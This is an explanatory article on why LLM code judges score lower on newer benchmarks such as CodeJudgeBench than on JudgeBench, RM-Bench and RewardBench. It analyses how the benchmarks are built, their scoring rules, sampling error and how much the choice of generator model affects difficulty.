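# Why LLM judges score lower on newer code-judging benchmarks than on earlier ones

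## What does a code-judging benchmark measure?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs and assess programs that other models wrote. An LLM used to assess programs is called an LLM judge. It receives a programming task, one or more candidate programs and an instruction such as "decide which of these two solutions is correct", then gives a verdict, usually after some written reasoning. The practice is recent. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies that use LLM judges in software engineering, one from 2023 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025.

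LLM judges make mistakes, so researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with the correct verdicts already recorded. Several benchmarks for judging code have appeared since 2024, and the same models score very differently on them. Judges with nearly perfect scores on the coding part of JudgeBench do much worse on the later CodeJudgeBench. The newer items may be harder, but the drop could also come from the scoring rules, errors in the answer key, or the presence of older items in the judges' training data. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of how benchmark items are made and what the final percentage means.

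### Why judge code without running it?

The surest way to find out whether a program works is to run it. A unit test feeds the program an input and checks the output against the expected one, and a program that passes every test in a good suite is probably correct. This is quick and easy for a contest puzzle. Testing a change to a real codebase requires an environment built for that repository, with a container image that fixes the version of every dependency, a curated set of tests and a working test runner. *Dockerless* (2026), which trains a model to do without such environments, calls the cost of building them prohibitive and adds that many codebases have no usable tests.

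Coding agents increase the amount of checking needed because they may produce many candidate patches for a single bug. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, describe pipelines in which a judge ranks the candidates before compilation, execution or human review. Training a model also requires many verdicts, and *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) points out that having a model check a patch against a reference solution can avoid the work of setting up a sandbox.

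Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that tests need self-contained, executable code, which is rare outside exercises. Passing tests is also weak evidence that a program is readable or secure. Human reviewers could assess what tests miss, but in a survey that He and colleagues cite, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, specialist knowledge and money.

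The benchmarks discussed here test execution-free judging, in which the judge gets only text and decides whether code is correct by reading it. For most items, someone has already run the code and withheld the result, so the score measures how well a model can predict that result from reading. Some newer systems let the judge run code. The verifier in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), for example, may run code in a sandbox and write its own tests, though it never sees the official ones.

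### From test results to a response pair

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for making such items, and *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same method for code.

A response pair starts with a programming problem that has a test suite. Both teams took their problems from LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new ones from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. A generator, the model whose programs the judge will later assess, writes several solutions to the same problem. A language model's output is partly random, so the solutions differ, and some may be right and others wrong. The tests are then run on each solution. Jiang and colleagues label a program good if it passes every test and bad if it fails even one. They pair one good program with one bad one, each drawn at random.

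For many problems there is no pair to draw. If all the samples pass, or all fail, the problem drops out, and this filter shapes the benchmark a good deal. Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p on each try and gets k independent tries. The problem survives with probability

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With five tries, a problem that the generator solves half the time has a 94% chance of yielding both a correct and an incorrect solution, which it must do to stay in the benchmark. That chance falls to 23% for a problem it solves 95% of the time and to 5% for one it solves 99% of the time. The remaining problems are therefore mostly ones that are hard but not impossible for that particular generator. Jiang and colleagues started from 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, of which 325 yielded such a pair from Claude-3.7-Sonnet and only 256 from Gemini-2.5-Pro.

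Tan and colleagues expect such pairs to be hard to judge as well. They argue that a model that cannot solve a problem consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They take both programs from the same generator, partly because a weak model's errors may be too obvious beside a strong model's solution. If the programs came from different models, a judge could also pick the winner by its style, and judges tend to favour text from their own model. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that pairs from a single generator may be unusually hard for that generator to judge.

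### One pair, looked at closely

Take an invented problem. Given a non-empty list of daily temperatures, return the number of days in the longest unbroken stretch in which every day after the first is warmer than the day before. Here is program A:

```python
def longest(t):
    best = run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(t)):
        if t[i] > t[i-1]:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
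            run = 1
    return max(best, run)
```

Program B is the same except for its last line, which reads `return best`.

Program B updates `best` only when a stretch breaks. On the temperatures 1, 2, 5, 3, the fall on the last day triggers the update, and both programs correctly return 3. On 3, 1, 2, 5, the longest stretch runs to the end of the list, so no update follows it and B returns 1 instead of 3. Both programs look equally competent. To prefer A for the right reason, a judge has to notice that the loop can finish in the middle of a stretch, and probably has to trace an input or two through the code. Zhao and colleagues say code differs from prose partly in that a tiny edit can make a correct program wrong, while two correct programs may share hardly any lines. Independently sampled programs often differ in many places, so the judge must also work out which differences matter.

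The tests behind the answer key can miss the same bug. If no test list ends on its longest warming stretch, B passes every test and enters the benchmark as a correct program. Tests can also fail in cruder ways. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited a published set of paired programs, some of which came from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. The released test code for the MBPP programs defined its checks but never called them, so it could not catch a wrong answer.

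### Putting the question to the judge

Jiang and colleagues write the judge's task as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the programming problem, r is the response or responses being judged, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and J is the verdict. The symbol ⊕ means that a template joins the parts into one prompt. In pairwise judging, r contains both programs, and the judge picks one. In pointwise judging, r contains one program at a time, the judge gives each a score, say from 1 to 5, and the program with the higher score wins.

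A five-point scale is coarse for this purpose. When Jiang and colleagues tried it with ten reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer, between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie. They attribute the ties to the lack of a direct comparison, and add that a graded scale suits correctness badly because code is either correct or not. They therefore use pairwise judging for their main results.

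A reward model does a related job by other means. Developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer so that it returns a single number, and train it on pairs of responses in which one carries the mark "preferred". Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses receive the rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is the preferred one is

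exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Rewards of 2 and 1, for instance, give a 73% probability that the first response is preferred, and so do 12 and 11, because only the difference counts. Reward models are mainly used in training, where an optimiser adjusts a chat model towards responses that earn high rewards. On a benchmark, the reward model scores each program separately, and the item counts as correct if the right program gets the higher reward. Ties are rare because the rewards have many decimal places. Unlike an LLM judge, this type of reward model writes no reasoning, but a benchmark can test both on the same pairs. Tan and colleagues see the two approaches converging.

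In pairwise judging, many judges tend to favour whichever program comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. Scoring each program separately avoids this bias. To account for it in pairwise tests, benchmark builders show each pair twice, with the programs swapped. Jiang and colleagues average the two results, which gives order-averaged accuracy. Tan and colleagues merge the two verdicts into one and count contradictory verdicts as wrong, which gives both-orders accuracy.

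The choice between order-averaged scoring and the both-orders rule affects chance level, the score that a judge with no ability would reach. A judge that flips a coin picks the right program half the time, so an order-averaged score of 50% is no better than guessing. A judge that always picks the first program also scores exactly 50%. Under the both-orders rule, the coin-flipping judge has to pick the right program in both orders, so it scores 25% on average, and the judge that always picks the first program scores zero.

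### The main benchmarks

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench for reward models. Its code section uses HumanEvalPack rather than sampled solutions. HumanEvalPack has 164 short exercises in each of six programming languages, each with a correct program and a version with a bug inserted by hand. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new solutions to the same 984 prompts, and 228 prompts produced both a correct and an incorrect one. They rendered each response in three styles, from terse to long and heavily formatted, to test whether presentation affects the verdict. They then paired every correct version with every incorrect one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt.

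Themis-CodeRewardBench is the most varied of the five and has 8,866 pairs, according to the *Themis* project page. Paul and colleagues combined existing datasets with code edits from GitHub, pairing the code before each edit with the code after it. Just over half of the pairs concern correctness, and the rest concern speed, memory use, readability or security.

| Benchmark | Built by | Date | Source of problems | Who wrote the programs | Code items | Basis of the label |
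|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | March 2024 | HumanEvalPack | People | 984 | Bugs inserted by hand |
| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues | October 2024 | HumanEvalPack | GPT-4o | 228, each in nine style pairings | Unit tests |
| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 42, plus 31 in a side experiment with Claude-3.5-Sonnet | Unit tests, with a second model as a check |
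| CodeJudgeBench | Jiang and colleagues | July 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Seven Claude, Gemini and Qwen models | 2,103 for code generation; 5,352 with code repair and test writing | Unit tests; known correct outputs for test writing |
| Themis-CodeRewardBench | Paul and colleagues | May 2026 | GitHub changes, contest sites, older benchmarks | Mostly people | 8,866 | Varies: tests, inserted bugs, agreement among several LLMs |

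JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so a single changed verdict moves the coding score by 2.4 percentage points. The code-generation part of CodeJudgeBench has 2,103 pairs, which reduces the effect of one verdict to about 0.05 points. However, those pairs come from at most 1,055 problems, so many problems occur more than once, with programs from different generators.

### Saturation, contamination, label error and difficulty mix

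*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that the results no longer separate them. When the best models score about the same but well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, because better models may still score higher.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems, solutions or labels in a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. LiveCodeBench adds new problems to limit this, but they only help when testing models whose training data predate them.

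A benchmark item has a label error when its recorded answer is wrong. Contest platforms are a likely source of these errors. *Who Judges the Judge* (2023) examined 939 coding problems and found that for 43.4% of them, the platform's tests had accepted at least one incorrect solution.

The headline score is an average over all items, so it depends on the difficulty mix, which is the proportion of easy, medium and hard items. The code-generation part of CodeJudgeBench has 694 easy, 580 medium and 829 hard pairs. Jiang and colleagues assigned these levels by counting how many of the strongest LLM judges got each pair right.

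## How far do scores fall, and are they comparable?

### Six judges on three benchmarks

Published scores for different benchmarks usually come from different judges, prompts and scoring rules, which makes them hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by testing the same six reasoning models on CodeJudgeBench and on code-generation pairs from JudgeBench and RM-Bench. All six did best on JudgeBench and worst on CodeJudgeBench.

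| Judge | JudgeBench (73 pairs) | RM-Bench (684 pairs) | CodeJudgeBench (2,103 pairs) | Drop from JudgeBench, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 95% | 87% | 82% | 13 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 95% | 87% | 79% | 16 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 98% | 82% | 77% | 21 |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 81% | 77% | 16 |
| Claude-4-Opus | 98% | 85% | 76% | 22 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 93% | 78% | 66% | 27 |

The average drop from JudgeBench to CodeJudgeBench is 19 points. Jiang and colleagues call Gemini-2.5-Pro's JudgeBench score near-perfect and conclude that the older benchmarks can no longer track progress in the latest models. JudgeBench ranks these six models poorly. Claude-4-Opus scores three points higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro on JudgeBench, a difference of about two pairs, but six points lower on CodeJudgeBench.

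Neither the age of a benchmark nor the difficulty of its source problems predicts the scores very well. RM-Bench is about as old as JudgeBench, and its problems are short exercises, while JudgeBench uses contest problems. Yet the six judges average 83% on RM-Bench, which is closer to their 76% on the newer CodeJudgeBench than to their 95% on JudgeBench.

The prompt probably explains little of the drop. For general-purpose judges, Jiang and colleagues used the prompt from JudgeBench, which tells the judge to write its own solution and then compare the two candidates with it. The judge must choose one program, and its score is its accuracy averaged over both orders of the programs. The CodeJudgeBench column above matches their main results, which used this procedure, and they describe no other procedure for the older pairs.

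Their full results cover 26 judges, with code-generation scores from 53% to 82%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores highest at 81.98%, followed by Claude-4-Sonnet at 79.15%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet-v2, which does not reason at length before answering, scores 58.32%, and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash scores 53.21%, barely better than guessing. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model trained on pairs of good and bad programs, scores 57.82%. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of these and may score higher, but that would not affect the comparison, which only requires using the same judge on each benchmark.

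CodeJudgeBench has two versions, so it helps to check which one a score comes from. The first, which Jiang and colleagues released in July 2025, had 4,260 pairs. The later one has 5,352, with all the added pairs being code-generation pairs from four more generators. The additions increased the code-generation set from 1,011 pairs to 2,103 but changed the scores little. Weighting the results for the three original generators by their numbers of pairs gives Gemini-2.5-Pro about 81.4% on the smaller set, compared with 82.0% on the larger one. The same calculation gives Claude-3.7-Sonnet 67.9% on the smaller set, compared with 66.3% on the larger one.

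### JudgeBench against RewardBench

JudgeBench was once the hard new benchmark. Tan and colleagues compared it with two reasoning datasets in RewardBench: HumanEvalPack and PRM Math, which pairs correct mathematical solutions with incorrect ones. The strongest reward model had reached 97% on those datasets. The best reward model on JudgeBench, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 64%.

The two percentages cover different subjects. Most of JudgeBench's 350 pairs test general knowledge or logical reasoning. The Skywork model scored 84% on the mathematics pairs and 50% on the coding pairs. None of the five reward models Tan and colleagues tested scored above 55% on coding, where guessing would give 50%. For code, the drop from RewardBench was probably even larger than the gap between the two percentages.

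Tan and colleagues also ran five LLM judges on older benchmarks, using the same prompt and scoring rule throughout. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 94% on the ordinary part of LLMBar, which tests whether a response follows its instructions, and 79.5% on MT-Bench, which tests chat responses. But it scored only 65.2% on FairEval and 66.5% on LLMEval, which are also older than JudgeBench. The recorded verdicts in those two come from human evaluators, whose preferences are partly subjective, so a judge can score badly by disagreeing with them even if the pairs are not especially hard.

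### Two ways to score contradictory verdicts

CodeJudgeBench reports order-averaged accuracy and JudgeBench both-orders accuracy, and the two diverge when a judge contradicts itself. Let c be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, and f the share on which it contradicts itself. A contradictory judge picks the correct program in one order and the incorrect one in the other. If ties are impossible, the scores are

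order-averaged accuracy = c + f/2

both-orders accuracy = c

The difference is half the share of contradictory pairs.

A judge that always gets 60% of the pairs right, and guesses at random each time it sees one of the others, would score 80% when its accuracy is averaged over both orders. Half of its guesses are right, which adds 20 points. If it had to be right in both orders to get credit for a pair, it would score 70%, because both guesses are right only a quarter of the time, which adds 10 points.

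The difference also depends on how the judge guesses:

| What the judge does with the 40% of pairs it does not know | Order-averaged accuracy | Both-orders accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a fresh coin for each order | 80% | 70% |
| Always picks the program shown first | 80% | 60% |
| Picks a program at random and sticks to it in both orders | 80% | 80% |

Real judges differ a good deal in how often they reverse their choice when the two responses are swapped. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested two judges on 500 RM-Bench prompts from several subjects, showing every style pairing in both orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 reversed its choice on 2.0% of the pairs, and JEV, the paper's own judge, on 8.5%. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes GPT-6's score by about one point and JEV's by about four.

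The both-orders rule can lower older judges' scores by more. Jiang and colleagues found that moving the correct program from one position to the other changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points. A judge with a gap that large must have given contradictory verdicts on at least 14% of the pairs, so it would lose at least seven points under the rule. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the least sensitive to position, while Claude-3.7-Sonnet tended to favour the program shown last.

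### Converting the published scores

JudgeBench, the older benchmark, has the stricter rule, so comparing its published scores with those of CodeJudgeBench understates the drop. The table below gives estimates of four CodeJudgeBench scores under the both-orders rule. The middle column assumes that when the judge does not know the answer, it guesses at random, independently in each order. An order-averaged score of A then becomes a both-orders score of (3A − 1)/2. The last column makes no assumption about how the judge guesses.

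| Judge | Published order-averaged score | Both-orders score if guesses are coin flips | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.0% | 73% | 64–82% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 79.2% | 69% | 58–79% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66.3% | 49% | 33–66% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet-v2 | 58.3% | 37% | 17–58% |

Comparing raw scores can understate the drop. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 64.3% on the coding part of JudgeBench, and its updated version scored 58.3% on CodeJudgeBench, six points lower. If the model's guesses are coin flips, converting the CodeJudgeBench score to JudgeBench's both-orders rule gives 37%, a drop of about 27 points. Converting the JudgeBench score to an order-averaged one instead gives 76%, a drop of 18 points. The two estimates differ because the both-orders rule gives less credit for lucky guesses, so the same difference in ability produces a larger difference in scores.

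Ties make the conversion less exact. JudgeBench accepts ties from judges that offer them, and it counts a pair as correct if the judge gives the correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other. Giving half a point for a tie would score that pair at only 75%.

The comparison of the six judges hardly depends on any of this. If Jiang and colleagues had scored the JudgeBench pairs under the both-orders rule, Gemini-2.5-Pro's 95% would correspond to an order-averaged score between 95% and 97.5%. Its drop would then be only slightly larger than the 13 points in the table, because a judge that scores this high has few wrong verdicts that could be counted differently.

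The both-orders rule also distorts comparisons within JudgeBench. A reward model that guesses still scores 50% on average, because order cannot affect its scores, but an LLM judge that flips a coin for each order averages only 25%. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the guessing level for LLM judges too, which is right only for a judge that repeats its guess when the order is swapped. By that standard, GPT-4o's overall score of 57% looks close to chance, and most of the judges fine-tuned for the task fall below chance. One of these, JudgeLM-7B, scored 25.1%, almost exactly the coin-flip average.

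For the same reason, Tan and colleagues' finding that reward models perform about as well as much more powerful LLMs should be interpreted with some care. The Skywork reward model and Claude-3.5-Sonnet both scored 64.3% overall on JudgeBench. Order-averaged scoring would not change the reward model's score, but it would give Claude an extra half point for every pair on which its two verdicts contradicted each other.

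This problem does not affect the drop from RewardBench to JudgeBench if only reward models are compared, because they have the same guessing level on both.

### When the newer benchmark has the stricter rule

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different format from the original RewardBench. It usually gives the model four responses, only one of them correct, so guessing yields 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. It has no coding section, but its scores illustrate how a change of format can lower a result by itself.

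Suppose a reward model ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If its comparisons with three wrong responses were independent, it would rank the correct response first 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. They are not independent, because all three use the same score for the correct response, so the result would probably lie between 73% and 90%. The new format could therefore lower this model's score by up to 17 points even if every wrong response were as easy to reject as before. Malik and colleagues also changed the prompts and the subjects, so it is hard to say how much of the 20-point drop comes from the format.

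Jiang and colleagues tried a similarly strict test on code. They sampled five programs for each problem and gave credit only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 42% on this test when judging its own programs, compared with 70% on ordinary pairs of its own programs, averaged over both presentation orders.

Pointwise judging also requires a choice about how to count ties, because the two programs in a pair often get the same score. When QwQ-32B rated the CodeJudgeBench programs one at a time, it scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the incorrect one higher in 7%, and it gave both the same score in 47%. Its accuracy on these same verdicts is 46% if ties count as wrong, 69% if they earn half a point, and 86% if the tester excludes them. That 40-point range is larger than any drop in the six-judge comparison.

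### Prompts and missing verdicts

Small additions to a prompt can change a judge's score considerably. Zhao and colleagues reran CodeJudgeBench with cues in the prompt that were irrelevant to which program was correct. In the test-writing task, a distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's score from 77.5% to 62.5%. That 15-point drop is larger than Gemini-2.5-Pro's drop between JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench, though it took a deliberate distraction to produce it.

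Ordinary differences between prompts may matter less. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench with a simple prompt that asked for a verdict and a longer one that told it to write its own answer first. GPT-4o got 26 of the 42 coding pairs right with the simple prompt and 25 with the longer one, though the longer prompt raised its score on the whole benchmark from 51% to 57%.

Benchmarks also differ in how much of the generator's response they show the judge. Jiang and colleagues compared showing judges the full response with showing them only the code, without comments. Showing only the code lowered the scores of 12 judges by about two points on average. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues add that judges are sensitive to changed variable names and misleading comments.

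Some judges often fail to give a usable verdict. Zhao and colleagues found that a general-purpose Qwen model answered in the requested format on only about 44% of inputs, and often kept writing until it ran out of space. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, used the requested format on about 99%. If unusable answers count as wrong, the general-purpose model cannot score above about 44%, however well it can judge code. If the tester drops them, the score covers less than half of the benchmark.

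### How much could be chance?

The coding part of JudgeBench has only 42 pairs, few enough for luck to affect scores. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got them all right, but a judge can do that without being perfect. If the pairs are independent, a judge with a true accuracy of p gets every pair right with probability p⁴², which is still 2.5% when p is 91.6%. The 95% confidence interval for o3-mini's true accuracy therefore runs from about 92% to 100%.

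Scores in the middle of the range are even less certain. Claude-3.5-Sonnet got 27 of the 42 pairs right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 49% to 77%. The earlier estimates of its drop are therefore rough, whichever scoring rule they use.

The six-judge comparison uses 73 JudgeBench pairs, which matches the total of the 42 in the main set and the 31 from the side experiment with Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score of 95% has a confidence interval of about 87% to 98%.

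CodeJudgeBench is far larger. If its 2,103 code-generation pairs were independent, Gemini-2.5-Pro's 82% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.6 points. But the margin may be wider, because the seven generators worked on the same pool of problems, and a judge that misunderstands a problem may get several of its pairs wrong. The pairs cover at least 430 different problems, since Gemini-2.5-Flash alone contributed one pair for each of 430.

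In the worst case, the generators' problems overlap as much as possible, and a judge gets either all the pairs for a problem right or all of them wrong. The 2,103 pairs then carry about as much information as 350 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to four points. Gemini-2.5-Pro's true accuracy on CodeJudgeBench could then be as high as 86%, which is still just below the bottom of its JudgeBench interval. Its drop was the smallest of the six, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap between these two benchmarks.

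The drop from RM-Bench to CodeJudgeBench is less certain. The 684 RM-Bench pairs include three for each of 228 coding prompts, and if a judge gets a prompt's three pairs either all right or all wrong, the margin of error on each RM-Bench score is about five points. Claude-3.7-Sonnet fell by 12 points, Claude-4-Opus by nine and Claude-4-Sonnet by eight, all more than sampling error is likely to produce. The drops of four or five points for QwQ-32B and the two Gemini models could be due to chance. All six judges fell, but this is weaker evidence than six independent drops would be, because they all judged the same pairs and an unusually easy selection from RM-Bench would have raised all their scores.

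## Are the mistakes in newer benchmarks harder to spot?

A response pair can be hard to judge because the problem is difficult or because the wrong program closely resembles a correct one. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the second reason, arguing that the strong models used to generate CodeJudgeBench's responses make subtle errors, while older benchmarks relied on weaker models such as GPT-4o, whose errors are easier to see. Testing this explanation requires separating the effect of the problems from the effect of the models that wrote the responses, and few benchmarks vary only one of the two.

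### Similar problems, different mistakes

JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench both take their coding problems from LiveCodeBench, so the source alone cannot explain the average drop of 19 points between them. However, JudgeBench used a release with just over 300 problems, while CodeJudgeBench used version 6, which has 1,055 problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Roughly two-thirds of the newer pool was missing from the older one. If those extra problems are harder on average, they would lower the scores regardless of who wrote the programs. Comparing judges' scores on problems from before and after JudgeBench's cut-off would help show whether this explains the drop, though judges may also do better on the earlier problems because they remember them.

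HumanEvalPack allows a closer comparison because RewardBench uses its hand-inserted bugs, while RM-Bench uses GPT-4o's failed attempts at the same exercises. Seven reward models have published scores on both kinds of pair. The HumanEvalPack scores below come from Paul and colleagues, who used 628 of its pairs. The RM-Bench scores come from Liu and colleagues and cover code pairs in which both responses have the same style.

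| Reward model | Bugs inserted by hand (HumanEvalPack) | GPT-4o's own mistakes (RM-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 98% | 57% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 97% | 54% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 97% | 58% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 97% | 54% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 96% | 56% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 95% | 50% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 90% | 58% |

The average score falls from 96% on hand-inserted bugs to 55%, barely above guessing, on pairs of programs that GPT-4o wrote separately. A hand-inserted bug is a small change to an otherwise correct program, so a reward model may only need to detect that one version looks odd. Two programs that GPT-4o wrote separately both look natural, and they can differ in dozens of harmless ways.

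RM-Bench's 228 prompts are probably harder than the rest of HumanEvalPack, because GPT-4o failed on each of them at least once. But that can't easily explain a drop of 40 points. Even if the seven models made no errors on the other 77% of the exercises, they would still need about 81% on the hand-inserted bugs in the 228 harder ones to average 96% overall, assuming that Paul and colleagues' selection contains a proportionate share of the harder exercises. On GPT-4o's mistakes in those same exercises, they average 55%. The type of mistake seems to matter a great deal, at least for reward models. Reasoning judges cope much better with GPT-4o's mistakes, averaging 83% on RM-Bench.

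### Bugs from GitHub

Themis-CodeRewardBench lets us compare several kinds of mistake using the same reward models. It covers eight programming languages, and about 4,800 of its pairs concern correctness. The table gives results for four reward models on the six datasets that make up the correctness pairs. Nemotron, Skywork and AceCodeRM are existing models, and Paul and colleagues trained Themis.

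| Dataset | Pairs | What the judge compares | Nemotron-70B | Skywork-V2-8B | AceCodeRM-32B | Themis-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPack | 628 | Short exercise with and without an inserted bug | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| DebugEval | 724 | LeetCode solution before and after a fix | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| MDEval | 134 | Hand-annotated bug, inspired by GitHub code, and its fix | 94% | 95% | 90% | 96% |
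| RunBugRun | 2,430 | Contest program before and after a repair | 88% | 85% | 71% | 92% |
| GitHub commits | 825 | Source file before and after a bug fix | 76% | 77% | 43% | 93% |
| MBPP+Fix (Hard) | 37 | Correct program and one that passes most tests | 57% | 38% | 65% | 89% |

HumanEvalPack no longer separates good reward models from mediocre ones. Twelve existing models score between 98.1% and 99.2% on it, but between 58% and 80% on the GitHub commits. Every reward model that Paul and colleagues tested did worse on the commits than on HumanEvalPack.

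DebugEval's LeetCode problems come partly from LiveCodeBench, yet AceCodeRM-32B scores 95% on DebugEval and only 58% on CodeJudgeBench's code-generation pairs. InternLM2-20B-Reward scores 94% on DebugEval and 50% on JudgeBench's coding pairs. Contest problems therefore do not by themselves make a pair hard for these models. Comparing a program with its own repaired version, as in DebugEval, is evidently much easier than comparing two separate attempts.

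The GitHub commits are hard for reasons that may have little to do with subtle bugs. Paul and colleagues looked for single-file changes in openly licensed projects. They trained classifiers to find likely bug fixes, then kept those from 2019 to early 2021 that the project had merged and not reversed. Several LLMs had to agree that each change had one clear purpose. The commits came without task descriptions that could serve as prompts, so a language model wrote one for each commit from both versions of the file.

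That model was told to write a problem statement equally likely to lead a competent developer to either version. This keeps the statement from giving away the answer, but the statement may also leave out the requirement that the old version violated. A contest problem normally defines the right output for every valid input, whereas a judge looking at a GitHub file may have to guess what the code was meant to do, without seeing the other files it depends on.

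Training on similar commits also makes a difference. Themis-32B scores 93% on the commits, and its training data included many earlier commits that Paul and colleagues had collected in the same way from other repositories. Its score suggests that the pair contains much of the information needed to pick the fixed version, and that other reward models had not learned to use it. Those models' poor results therefore do not show that bugs in real projects are inherently harder to spot.

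MBPP+Fix (Hard) measures the effect of subtle mistakes more directly, since the wrong program in each pair passes a high proportion of its tests. Paul and colleagues conclude from the low scores that most reward models cannot distinguish degrees of partial correctness. With 37 pairs, though, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. Some models also score far below the 50% expected from guessing, and UltraRM-13B picked the right program in only six pairs. The dataset mixes programs written by people and by models, so some reward models may be choosing the wrong program because they prefer its style.

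### Pairs at the edge of a model's ability

A problem drops out if a generator always or never solves it, so the difficulty of the remaining pairs depends on that generator. Jiang and colleagues took five samples per problem, and their counts show how close the remaining problems are to the limit of what the generator can solve. Gemini-2.5-Pro produced pairs for 256 problems. It solved 158 of them four times, 51 two or three times and 47 once, for an average success rate of about 63%. Claude-3.7-Sonnet averaged about 57% over its 325 problems.

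When the same model writes the programs and judges them, it is judging solutions to a problem that it gets wrong perhaps two times in five. The prompt makes the judge write its own solution first. If that solution contains the same mistake as the wrong program, the comparison will favour the wrong program. Even when the judge's solution is right, the wrong program contains an error that this model tends to make, so the judge probably does not treat it as unusual.

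A judge much stronger than the model that wrote the answers is better able to spot the mistakes in them. JudgeBench's main coding pairs come from problems that GPT-4o solved on some attempts and failed on others, but Claude-3.5-Sonnet solved 37 of those 42 problems when Tan and colleagues tested it. The reasoning models that now score above 90% on JudgeBench are stronger still. As models improve, a benchmark built around an old generator gets easier even if none of its pairs change. CodeJudgeBench uses stronger generators, and five of its seven are also among the six judges in the comparison of three benchmarks.

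### What happens when the generator changes?

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of the model that generates the responses by building a second version of JudgeBench from Claude-3.5-Sonnet's responses. The original has 350 pairs and the second version has 270. They gave both versions to the same five judges.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude-3.5-Sonnet's pairs | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
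| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% | −19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.3% | 45.2% | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 36.7% | −4.2 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% | −0.9 |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet fell from first place to third when it had to judge its own responses. GPT-4o's score also fell slightly, even though it no longer had to judge its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that Claude-3.5-Sonnet reasons better and so produces pairs that are harder to tell apart in general. The Llama models' results support this interpretation, because their scores fell by four and seven points even though they generated neither set.

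The second version has a larger share of general-knowledge pairs, but this hardly affects the result. If each judge kept its original accuracy in every subject, Claude-3.5-Sonnet would score 63.8% on the new mix and GPT-4o would score 55.4%. The small number of programming pairs, 31 of the 270 new ones, is a bigger limitation for code. The experiment shows that changing the generator can make a benchmark harder, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect is for code.

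CodeJudgeBench has much more data on this. Jiang and colleagues report separate results for 12 judges on the pairs from three generators. The table shows the order-averaged scores of five judges that were also in the comparison with JudgeBench, plus the average for all 12.

| Judge | Claude-3.7-Sonnet's pairs (325) | Gemini-2.5-Flash's pairs (430) | Gemini-2.5-Pro's pairs (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
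| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90% | 81% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B | 88% | 72% | 66% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 87% | 77% | 72% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 71% | 68% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 73% | 66% | 63% |
| Average of 12 judges | 79% | 69% | 65% |

How far scores fall depends on which model's pairs the benchmark uses, even when the problem pool is the same. The five judges average 95% on JudgeBench. They would average 85% on CodeJudgeBench if it contained only Claude-3.7-Sonnet's pairs, a drop of 10 points, and 68% if it contained only Gemini-2.5-Pro's pairs, a drop of 27 points.

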